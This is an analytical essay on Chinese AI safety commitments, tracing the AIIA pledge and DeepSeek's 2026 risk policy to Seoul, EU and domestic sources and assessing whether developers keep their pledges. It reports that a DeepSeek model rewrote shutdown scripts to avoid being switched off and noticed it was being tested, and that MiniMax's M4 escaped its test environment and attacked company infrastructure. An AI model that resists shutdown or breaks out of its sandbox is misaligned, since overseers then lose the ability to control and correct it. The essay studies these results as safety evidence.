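CAICT's reports support part of this argument. The 2026 report states that CAICT drafted the pledge and issued it through the AIIA, and CAICT had also summarised the Seoul commitments that same month. The drafters had other ways of learning about Seoul. Chinese representatives attended the summit, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, and Zhipu signed both texts.

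The Chinese titles provide further evidence, which translations don't show. CAICT's Chinese name for the Seoul text is 前沿人工智能安全承诺, "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It called its own text 人工智能安全承诺, the same title without "frontier". When the AIIA drafted an earlier pledge in 2019, it used 公约, meaning a pact or joint pledge, rather than 承诺, "commitments". The new title is fairly plain, so the drafters could have chosen it independently, but the change of word after Seoul makes that less likely.

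The shared promises are weaker evidence than Singer suggests, because most of them predate the Seoul summit. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records eight voluntary commitments by American companies. The Seoul text's list of best practices repeats all eight in the same order, with small changes. Nearly everything the AIIA pledge shares with that list is therefore also in the American document, which CAICT's 2024 report mentions.

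In two places the Chinese pledge is slightly closer to the White House text than to the Seoul text. The AIIA companies promise to study bias and discrimination and to help with challenges "faced by society". The White House text also names bias and discrimination and refers to "society's greatest challenges", whereas the Seoul text has "societal risks" and "the world's greatest challenges". These are small matches between English versions, but they make it harder to treat the pledge's similarity to the Seoul text as proof that its drafters copied from Seoul.

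#### Domestic sources

The AIIA had also written about many of these subjects before. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) translates its draft of May 2019, five years before Seoul. Under the draft, companies and research bodies would promise to evaluate the safety and potential risks of AI systems throughout their life cycle, make the systems more transparent, protect data, prevent discrimination and continue to study the risks of AI. One article would require that humans be able to supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid losing control. This article addresses control more clearly than anything in the 2024 pledge.

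Some of the pledge's domestic language is hard to recognize in English. In the preamble to the 2024 pledge, the companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", which sounds like language from an international summit. The Chinese in the 2025 version means supervision by all sectors of society, and the 2019 draft likewise calls for signatories to "accept society's supervision". The promise of a "people-centered" approach also has Chinese precedents, including the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published three months before the pledge.

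The 2019 draft does not mention red-teaming, dedicated safety teams or reports on a model's limitations, but red-teaming did not necessarily come from Seoul. In April 2024, a month before the summit, CAICT and the AIIA launched a safety benchmark for large models with more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 templates for prompt attacks. The alliance had published a risk management system in December 2023. By the end of 2024 red-teaming was so common that its presence in both pledges is weak evidence that one drew on the other, just as a security clause in two privacy laws would be.

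The order of the Chinese pledge also seems to have a domestic source. Commitments II, III and IV cover models, data and infrastructure. CAICT's 2024 report divides the technical risks of AI in much the same way, into data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure. The Seoul text is instead organized around assessing risks, accounting for them and disclosing them. However, CAICT says it drew widely on international experience for its report, so the domestic source may itself have foreign sources.

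The Seoul commitments very probably prompted the AIIA pledge and influenced its format, judging by the timing, the contacts, the title and CAICT's knowledge of the Seoul text. There is much weaker evidence that the drafters worked through Seoul's clauses one by one. The two texts share no mistake or peculiar provision, and the closest matches in wording have an older American source. CAICT's 2026 report describes both pledges in the same paragraph but does not present one as the source of the other. The evidence of borrowing is stronger for the PIPL, whose drafters publicly acknowledged using foreign law and adopted distinctive European language on the law's reach abroad.

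### Why the red lines are missing

Ignorance of the Seoul commitments is an implausible explanation. CAICT had summarized them itself, and the UK government's May 2024 announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed the promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models among its main points and mentioned that a Chinese company had made it. After the AIIA pledge came out, CAICT asked signatories how they were carrying it out. Concordia AI reports that this request cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which contain thresholds.

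Singer suggests that the pledge may have left out red lines because they would have looked like a return to heavy regulation. The Chinese government wants AI to increase growth, and it has been trying to reassure technology companies after the crackdown on the industry during the COVID-19 pandemic. The explanation fits these priorities, but neither CAICT nor the companies have published drafts that would confirm it.

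A simpler reason may be the variety of companies that signed, which could have left the pledge without thresholds even if no official had objected to them. The signatories include frontier developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also China Mobile, the security company 360 and Megvii, which is best known for facial recognition. A rule on when to stop developing the world's most capable models would hardly have affected some of these companies, while tests in finance and healthcare, data protection and emergency plans are relevant to nearly all of them.

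These explanations are compatible, but only Singer's attributes the omission to state policy. The pledge gives the state no role, unlike the PIPL, whose drafters gave the CAC extra powers at several points. The Seoul companies, by contrast, promise to seek input on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to share with those parties information they cannot publish. Chinese officials may not have needed such a clause, because CAICT belongs to MIIT's system and already coordinates the pledge.

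Singer also argues that when China adopts foreign ideas on AI, it often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" shortly before joining an international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The preamble to the AIIA pledge fits this description, because in it the companies promise to use "high-level safety" to support "high-quality development", two stock phrases of Chinese policy.

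The 2019 draft complicates the claim because at least some of the Chinese roots are real. The AIIA was discussing loss of control years before companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds. Singer and colleagues themselves trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. International meetings and statements later helped make those scientists respectable. If domestic wording always counts as a disguise for foreign ideas, no Chinese document could disprove the theory.

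But Singer's argument implied that Chinese companies would move closer to the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed them within a month of his article. The next version of the Chinese pledge was another test of this prediction.

### The July 2025 restatement

CAICT presented the new version with three other members of CnAISDA: Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second think tank under MIIT. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attended the session. CAICT's announcement includes the full text in Chinese and English. The preamble now names the network's members as the initiators. The English title has changed from "safety" to "security and safety", but this is only a change in translation, since the Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*.

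The first five commitments are almost the same as in 2024. Companies still promise to set baselines, and there is still no promise to stop. Most of the changes are in the last part of the text:

- **Commitment VI** now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields". Companies promise to assess how people might misuse AI in these fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not define. The references to bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots have gone.
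- **Commitment VII** is new. Companies promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, educate the public and help to close the "intelligence divide" between those who benefit from AI and those who do not.

AI Frontiers describes the result as putting marginally more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, which is fair for misuse. But the phrase about uncontrollable elements, now deleted, was the pledge's only explicit reference to AI that people might fail to control, one of the main worries behind frontier safety frameworks. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter commitment, and CAICT did not explain the deletion in its announcement.

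Commitment VII brings the pledge somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments, in which companies also agreed to work towards sharing information. Much of the rest has a Chinese precedent in the 2019 draft, under which signatories would share their experience of governance, educate the public, retrain workers and "continuously narrow the intelligence gap".

The two language versions also seem to be written for different readers. In the English version, the signatories hope to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version has only "the trust of society". This fits CnAISDA's main function, which according to Singer and colleagues is to represent China in international discussions. They found few signs that CnAISDA would test models or do other regulatory work in China.

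CnAISDA had endorsed thresholds five months earlier. The founding document it launched in Paris in February 2025, which AI Frontiers quotes, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. CAICT was a founding member. The Chinese institutions behind the restatement were therefore willing to support thresholds as a goal for international cooperation, but they did not write them into Chinese companies' promises. This fits Singer's view that red lines seemed too restrictive at home, so the absence of thresholds from the pledge is poor evidence that Chinese experts reject the idea.

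## DeepSeek's 2026 risk policy and its possible sources

On 3 December 2026, two years after signing the AIIA pledge, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on systemic risk, *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company will not go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The pledge contains no such promise. Much of the policy's vocabulary resembles that of an EU document, while the committee that oversees the policy looks like one that Chinese regulations require.

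### What the policy covers

The policy covers four risks. Two of them, cyberattacks and chemical or biological harm, involve people misusing a model, for example to design a weapon that would once have required a specialist. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. This last category includes models that copy or improve themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

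Liu explains that DeepSeek judges a model's risk by what it can do, how it tends to behave, what resources it can call on and where people deploy it. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that both can and tends to. Its evaluators therefore have to find out what each model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

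The answer to the last of these depends on how DeepSeek releases the model. The company hosts its models on its website and through an API, and it also publishes the weights of many of them for anyone to download. It can filter requests and answers on the hosted service, but the filters don't come with downloaded weights. Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek therefore tests the model without filters. Hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals, and a model that is safe enough to host may not be safe enough to publish.

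DeepSeek says in the policy that it will keep publishing weights. It argues that this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect a model's behaviour and lets users keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, which makes society less dependent on any single system.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest current open-weight models and the leading closed models, which users can reach only through a hosted service. It does this separately for each of the four risks, because a model with unremarkable overall scores could still be unusually good at, for example, finding security holes.

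| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| **L2** | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
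| **L3** | Level with or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally; approval by the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis examines how close a model comes to a level of risk the company would not accept, and the safety margin is the remaining distance. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment for this instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek has also not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models, so outsiders may learn that it found a margin but not how large the margin was.

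Accounts of the policy differ on what DeepSeek compares. 程 describes an L1 model as one with lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, whereas Yicai Global describes it as one with lower capabilities. The difference could matter for a fairly weak model with poor safeguards, which would be in L1 if only capability counted but perhaps in L2 if DeepSeek compared risks.

For each possible harm, the company also records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the danger. If the risk is unacceptable, the company's options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability.

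The policy is meant to cover a model's whole life cycle, but its tiers and its promise to stop concern release, while the Seoul promise also covers development. 程 reports no promise from DeepSeek to stop training a model or using it internally. This is a significant gap in addressing loss of control, because a model that can improve itself might become dangerous inside the company before its release.

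### One model, two years

Suppose that DeepSeek finishes a new model in 2027. The scores in this table are invented, with higher numbers meaning greater danger.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
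| Loss of control | 40 | 70 | 35 | L1 |

The new model averages about 55, slightly above the open-weight model's 51 and far below the closed model's 75. A single overall grade would have put it in L2 and hidden its skill at manipulation. Under DeepSeek's method, that skill alone triggers the strictest rule.

The company's experts now have to decide where the red line for manipulation lies. They might draw it at the point where a model can change many voters' minds without a skilled operator. If they find that this model still needs substantial expert help, and the ethics committee agrees that the margin is large enough, DeepSeek can publish the weights once it has also met the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. Otherwise, it could weaken the model's ability to manipulate people and retest it, or offer the model only on its website, with filters, if the model passes the separate review for that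 channel.

Suppose DeepSeek shelves the model for a year, and by 2028 another developer has published an open-weight model that scores 72, 60, 68 and 50 in the four areas. DeepSeek's unchanged model scores lower in all four, so it is now in L1, and the company can publish the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

This result can be defended, because publishing a model may add little danger if anyone can already download a more dangerous one. But if several developers reason this way and keep overtaking one another, the models in circulation could become much more dangerous even though each release seems like a small step. DeepSeek might catch this problem by recording each release's cumulative contribution, if it gives that record enough weight. The red-line analysis would be a better safeguard because it concerns absolute danger, but the policy requires it only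 from L2 upwards.

DeepSeek's most recent outside test suggests that L1 could be a common result. The company commissioned the Beijing organisation Concordia AI to examine the new August 2026 version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, which would probably put it in L1 in each area.

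The same assessment shows that a model in a low tier can still be unsafe. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. When testers adapted their attacks as they tried to bypass its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Even so, the figures support DeepSeek's decision to examine tendencies as well as capabilities, and to test models without filters before publishing them.

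### The EU's Code of Practice

The most interesting possible foreign source is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. In its safety and security chapter, companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk commit to writing a safety framework, assessing each model's risks and reporting to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

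The Code requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear harm. Manipulation is the most telling match because developers disagree about including it, while nearly any list of severe AI risks would include cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from the main categories of its framework in 2025.

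Some of the descriptions also match. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and according to Liu, DeepSeek's policy lists the same three actions in the same order. Both documents also describe AI as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. The section on security is another close match. According to 程, DeepSeek will protect its models against systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and the theft of model parameters, and the Code lists unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft.

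DeepSeek's general term for these dangers may also come from the AI Act. The policy calls them "systemic risks" and links them to general-purpose models with high-impact, dual-use capabilities, meaning ones that can be used for both good and harm. The Act similarly links systemic risk to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. Elsewhere the phrase often refers to other risks, such as mass unemployment or a society's dependence on a few AI companies.

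The two documents' methods are similar in outline but differ in important details:

- **Tendencies.** The Code treats a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) as separate sources of risk. DeepSeek's distinction between what a model can do, what it tends to do and what resources it can use is very close to this.
- **Safety margin.** Under the Code, a company must leave a margin for every systemic risk, to allow for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. DeepSeek makes the margin a condition only at L3.
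- **Reference models.** The Code lets a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", usually one that has already been through a full risk assessment. The company must also know that model well. DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest ones available, whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe, and it can know little about how its competitors build their closed models.

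The Code's security rules do contain something closer to L1. A company need not follow them for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is much like DeepSeek's, since guarding a model achieves little if thieves can get a better one for free. But DeepSeek applies the comparison to a more important decision, whether to publish the weights. It may also have taken the idea from the general debate about open models, where researchers often argue for judging a release by the danger it adds.

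The Code's language very probably reached DeepSeek, though perhaps through an intermediary. Two teams might independently choose the same four risks, but they are unlikely to define one of them with the same three verbs and then list the same three security failures in the same order. These matches in wording are better evidence than anything that links the AIIA pledge to the Seoul commitments, but they do not prove that DeepSeek's drafters used the Code. The press coverage does not report any reference to the Code in the policy, and DeepSeek has not acknowledged it as a source, whereas the PIPL's drafters did acknowledge EU law.

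There were several possible intermediaries. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the third draft of the Code and is available in simplified Chinese. METR later revised it to follow the Code's safety and security chapter. Another possibility is Concordia AI, one of 20 organisations that the European AI Office selected in 2026 for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek's model, published a week before the policy, has "systemic risk" in its title and uses nearly the same list of risks. Concordia also helped write the only source that reports of DeepSeek's policy name.

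### The Shanghai framework

That source is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework. The first version came out in July 2025, two weeks after the EU's Code. In an accompanying technical report, researchers applied the framework to existing models. A revised technical report, version 1.5, followed in early 2026.

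The first version analyses a risk through three elements: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, one risk is that an AI agent is used to attack a hospital's computers, or attacks them on its own. The deployment environment might be an agent with internet access and permission to run code. The threat source could be a criminal who instructs the agent, or the agent itself if it pursues a goal nobody gave it. The enabling capability is the skill to find and exploit a weakness in the hospital's network. A developer can reduce the risk by changing any of the three elements, such as by removing the agent's internet access.

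The framework then sets two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and can go into routine use. Those between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis very likely comes from this framework, since the policy cites it. DeepSeek's three tiers are less likely to come from it, even though the framework also has three zones. The tiers depend on how a model compares with its competitors, so a model can drop from L3 to L1 when they improve, but it stays in the framework's red zone however dangerous they become. DeepSeek seems to have combined the framework's absolute limits with a relative system for deciding which models need checking against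 them.

The account of risk in DeepSeek's policy could have come from either the Shanghai framework or the Code. The Shanghai framework also includes deployment environment and capability, but DeepSeek's emphasis on a model's tendencies and its use of "systemic risk" are closer to the Code. In the first version of the Shanghai framework, systemic risk was only one category, alongside misuse, accidents and loss of control. If version 2.0 adopted the European meaning, DeepSeek could have taken it from that version.

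The Shanghai framework has foreign sources of its own. Its stages include risk identification, analysis and evaluation, which are also the standard steps in ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that China has adopted as a national one. Setting intolerable thresholds in advance was central to the Seoul commitments. Red lines are harder to assign to one country, since Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a joint list of them at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The framework also has a Chinese guiding principle, the Shanghai laboratory's "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same pace.

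DeepSeek could therefore have received European or international ideas through a Chinese document it cited, much as a third country might copy a European privacy rule from China. This would help explain why the policy cites a domestic source and still sounds European. It would also weaken any claim that DeepSeek's staff deliberately kept some parts of the Code and rejected others, because they may have worked mostly from someone else's adaptation of it.

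### The ethics committee

The committee's origin is easier to identify. DeepSeek calls it an "AI science and technology ethics committee" (人工智能科技伦理委员会). It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts can join when necessary. The committee supervises the policy, and DeepSeek needs its approval to publish the weights of any model at L2 or above.

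China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, require companies that do ethically sensitive research in fields such as medicine or AI to set up a science and technology ethics committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including one chair and some vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same name, minimum size and offices. The EU Code requires companies to assign responsibility for risk at several levels but does not require such a committee. In August 2025, MIIT published draft rules that adapted the ethics system specifically to AI.

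This requirement also resembles foreign ones. Ethics committees spread around the world through medical research, and American rules have long required hospitals and universities to submit experiments on human subjects to a board of at least five people, including one from outside the institution. But DeepSeek did not need to look abroad for its committee, because Chinese regulations already described one.

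DeepSeek's committee decides whether a finished model is safe enough to publish, a job that the 2023 rules did not specifically provide for. Those rules mainly concern whether a research project should begin and how researchers should carry it out. On paper, the committee has considerable power over one of the company's most important commercial decisions.

The committee's independence is more doubtful. The 2023 rules require a committee to include members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek's policy, as Yicai Global describes it, allows outside experts to be invited but does not require any. The company may have appointed some anyway. The product and operations teams, which may have reasons to want a release to go ahead, also have seats. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, which gives some protection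 against pressure at the earlier evaluation stage.

### Comparison with the privacy law

If the Code was a source, directly or not, DeepSeek kept the Code's list of risks except nuclear and radiological harm. It also kept the attention to tendencies, the safety margin and the principle that a company should not release a model whose risks are unacceptable. It left out most of the Code's external supervision, and it records its safety margin internally. The Code's signatories must send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, report serious incidents and, in most cases, have independent experts test their models.

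The largest additions concern open weights: the separate approvals, the tests without filters and the tiers based on other developers' models. DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. In each card, the company will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give its reasons for the release. It will also explain how it handled personal information in the training data, a subject the PIPL already regulates.

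DeepSeek's policy looks more like the PIPL than the AIIA pledge does. The PIPL adopted mechanisms from the GDPR and changed who controlled them. DeepSeek likewise adopted thresholds, the most demanding part of foreign safety frameworks, and changed how they operate, while the pledge omitted them. Most of the policy's departures from the Code also serve a consistent aim of letting DeepSeek continue to publish weights and keep the final decision for itself.

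However, the aim is the company's own, so the comparison with the PIPL is less exact. The PIPL reserves several decisions for the CAC, whereas DeepSeek's policy, as reported, leaves none to any state body. That is normal for such a policy, since Anthropic and OpenAI also write their own frameworks and judge whether they have met them. DeepSeek's control over its own safety margin does not look distinctively Chinese when compared with those frameworks instead of the Code.

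The state exerts its influence mainly through the ethics committee. The 2023 rules list some kinds of research that need a further review by outside experts, organised by a local government or the ministry in charge of the industry. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. If officials wanted more control over the release of powerful models, they could extend the list, and DeepSeek's committee would then have to send them its decisions for review.

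## Whether Chinese developers do what they pledged

DeepSeek published its policy only in December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether the company will hold back a model because of it. The AIIA pledge and the Seoul commitments, both from 2024, have had more time to affect what developers do.

### What would count as substance

A safety pledge has substance if it changes what companies do. A company might test for the dangers it has named, publish the results, delay or change a release because of them, or let outsiders check what it reports.

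Tests alone are weak evidence, because a company can choose easy ones and ignore the results. Publication helps, since readers can at least see what the company tested for. Changing a release is more persuasive because the company usually loses users or revenue by doing so, but companies also change releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

Outside checks depend on access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares American and Chinese models and cites the EU Code of Practice on what evaluators need, including enough time, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the results of the company's earlier tests. An open-weight model gives outsiders some of this automatically, since it comes without filters. In that respect, many Chinese models are easier to check than the leading American ones. But a download doesn't include the company's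 own test results, and by the time outsiders have the weights, it is too late to stop the release.

The AIIA signatories promised to test their models before release and to publish information about risks and safety measures, but they did not promise to publish test results. A company that tests in private may therefore be keeping its word on testing, although an outsider can't tell it apart from a company that doesn't test.

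The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, which is whether a company has published a safety framework. In 2025, after the February deadline, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments.

### The SemiAnalysis count

The broadest evidence on whether developers publish safety results comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. It checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 for published safety results it could match to a specific model. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. At least six of them had signed the AIIA pledge. The figures below come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

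| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither of these | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 releases in the last row presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests privately. The count is only a lower limit on how many models they tested. If they published results for one in ten of the models they tested, they would have tested about 310 of the 857.

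The choice of releases also affects the percentage. The period begins almost four years before the AIIA pledge, so it includes releases that came too early to break it. Counting every release gives a minor variant as much weight as a flagship. A developer that released one model in eight sizes and published a safety report only on the largest would probably score one out of eight, even if the largest was the only one capable of serious harm.

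Even allowing for these objections, the companies' record on publication is poor. If half of the releases were too old or too minor to matter, and all 31 published results belonged to the other half, the share would still be only about 7%. The figure of nine is perhaps more troubling, because a result published after launch comes too late for anyone deciding on the first day whether to install the model.

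The count is much weaker evidence about testing. China requires tests before a chatbot can be registered, so the companies have done more testing than they have published. But those tests give little reason to think the companies checked for risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

### Tests and disclosures through CAICT

In July 2025 CAICT released its own evaluations of 15 models from three signatories of the AIIA pledge: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and called the risk of the remaining one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

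CAICT was clearly willing to give Chinese models poor marks, but it withheld the models' names in most of its results. For example, it reported that one Chinese 2025 reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. It did not say which model, so a business choosing a model can do little with that information.

What the tests cover also matters. In a test of DeepSeek's R1 that did name the model, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and treated this as a content problem. Other work came closer to the concerns of the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests in which a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank gave loss of control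 a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

CAICT's evaluations are also partly voluntary. For the 2026 round, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards, it invited companies to register their models, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay away. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whom ChinAI cites, explains that Chinese rules for frontier AI depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, and do not require regular red-teaming.

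Official supervision may become stricter. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to evaluate AI models. Their concerns include data leaks and hallucinations. Outside the government, Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests frontier models from several countries. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies can't veto these results, although some developers, including DeepSeek, also commission assessments from Concordia.

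#### Was there a second round to sign?

Accounts differ on the expanded commitments that CAICT and its partners presented in July 2025. AI Frontiers calls them a second round and describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent." On this reading, China's best-known developer could have renewed its promise but did not.

The other reading is that the July text was only a work plan, which companies did not yet have to sign. The preamble gives this some support, since it names CnAISDA's research institutions as the initiators. But the text contains promises that only companies could carry out, such as testing their models before release, so at some point the organisers must have wanted companies to accept it.

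DeepSeek's absence in 2025 is weak evidence on either reading. The new text mostly repeats the 2024 pledge, which the company signed, and nobody has reported that DeepSeek withdrew. Its later risk policy also goes further on releases than either version of the pledge, so anyone who took its absence as a sign of indifference would have predicted badly.

### Three releases in 2026

Three Chinese developers restricted or altered major releases in the second half of 2026 because of the models' cyberattack capabilities. Officials were reconsidering export rules at the same time. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials met AI companies in July to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026)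 names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining new export controls, which it concluded would not end open-weight releases.

#### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

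Z.ai was partly responsible for the problem, because it had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, though the best American models scored more than 76%.

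The delay is consistent with Z.ai's two pledges. Z.ai had promised in both to test its models, and the AIIA pledge also calls for appropriate measures when a company releases a model openly. But Z.ai announced how long the delay would last before the tests were finished, which suggests that it had already decided to publish and was using the time to prepare. A Seoul-style threshold would have left open the possibility of not publishing at all. The model card gives detailed capability scores but no results from the safety review.

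The timing fits the regulatory explanation better. Officials had consulted the company about export controls only weeks earlier, and a voluntary delay might have helped persuade them that developers could manage the risk without a licensing system. There is no direct evidence that officials asked for the delay.

Commercial interest could also explain the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the delay applied to the weights, while customers could already use the model through Z.ai's paid services. Two weeks without a free alternative would be welcome to a company whose finances a Bloomberg analyst called "completely unsustainable". Warning that a model has dangerous skills also advertises those skills, and on the same day Z.ai launched a site listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its models had found. These motives are hard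 to separate, but Z.ai gave up so little by waiting that it would be rash to give the pledges much credit for the delay.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot gave up more when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

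The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than that model, but Moonshot had given up performance in a field where its rivals advertise their scores. Unlike a filter, the change also remains when someone downloads the model. But a well-equipped attacker might restore some of what Moonshot left out by training the model further, since Z.ai produced all of GLM-5.3's gains through further training of an existing base model.

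Moonshot may have been trying to keep its weights acceptable to Chinese officials, since the new export controls arrived in the same month. The Seoul commitments can't be the direct cause, because Moonshot did not sign them, and the AIIA pledge does not require companies to remove dangerous capabilities.

Moonshot also had reasons to worry about opinion abroad. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. A few days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art could greatly increase the threat from hackers. A company that wants foreigners to use its weights has an interest in answering such warnings. These pressures explain the timing better than a pledge from 2024, but Moonshot may also have been concerned about misuse.

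#### MiniMax M4

MiniMax, which signed both the AIIA pledge and the Seoul commitments, gave the most alarming account of a model's abilities. It said that during tests and training, its M4 model broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly reported breaking. The model also combined security flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure, which led MiniMax to strengthen its defences. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them to a limited group of "compliant domestic research institutions".

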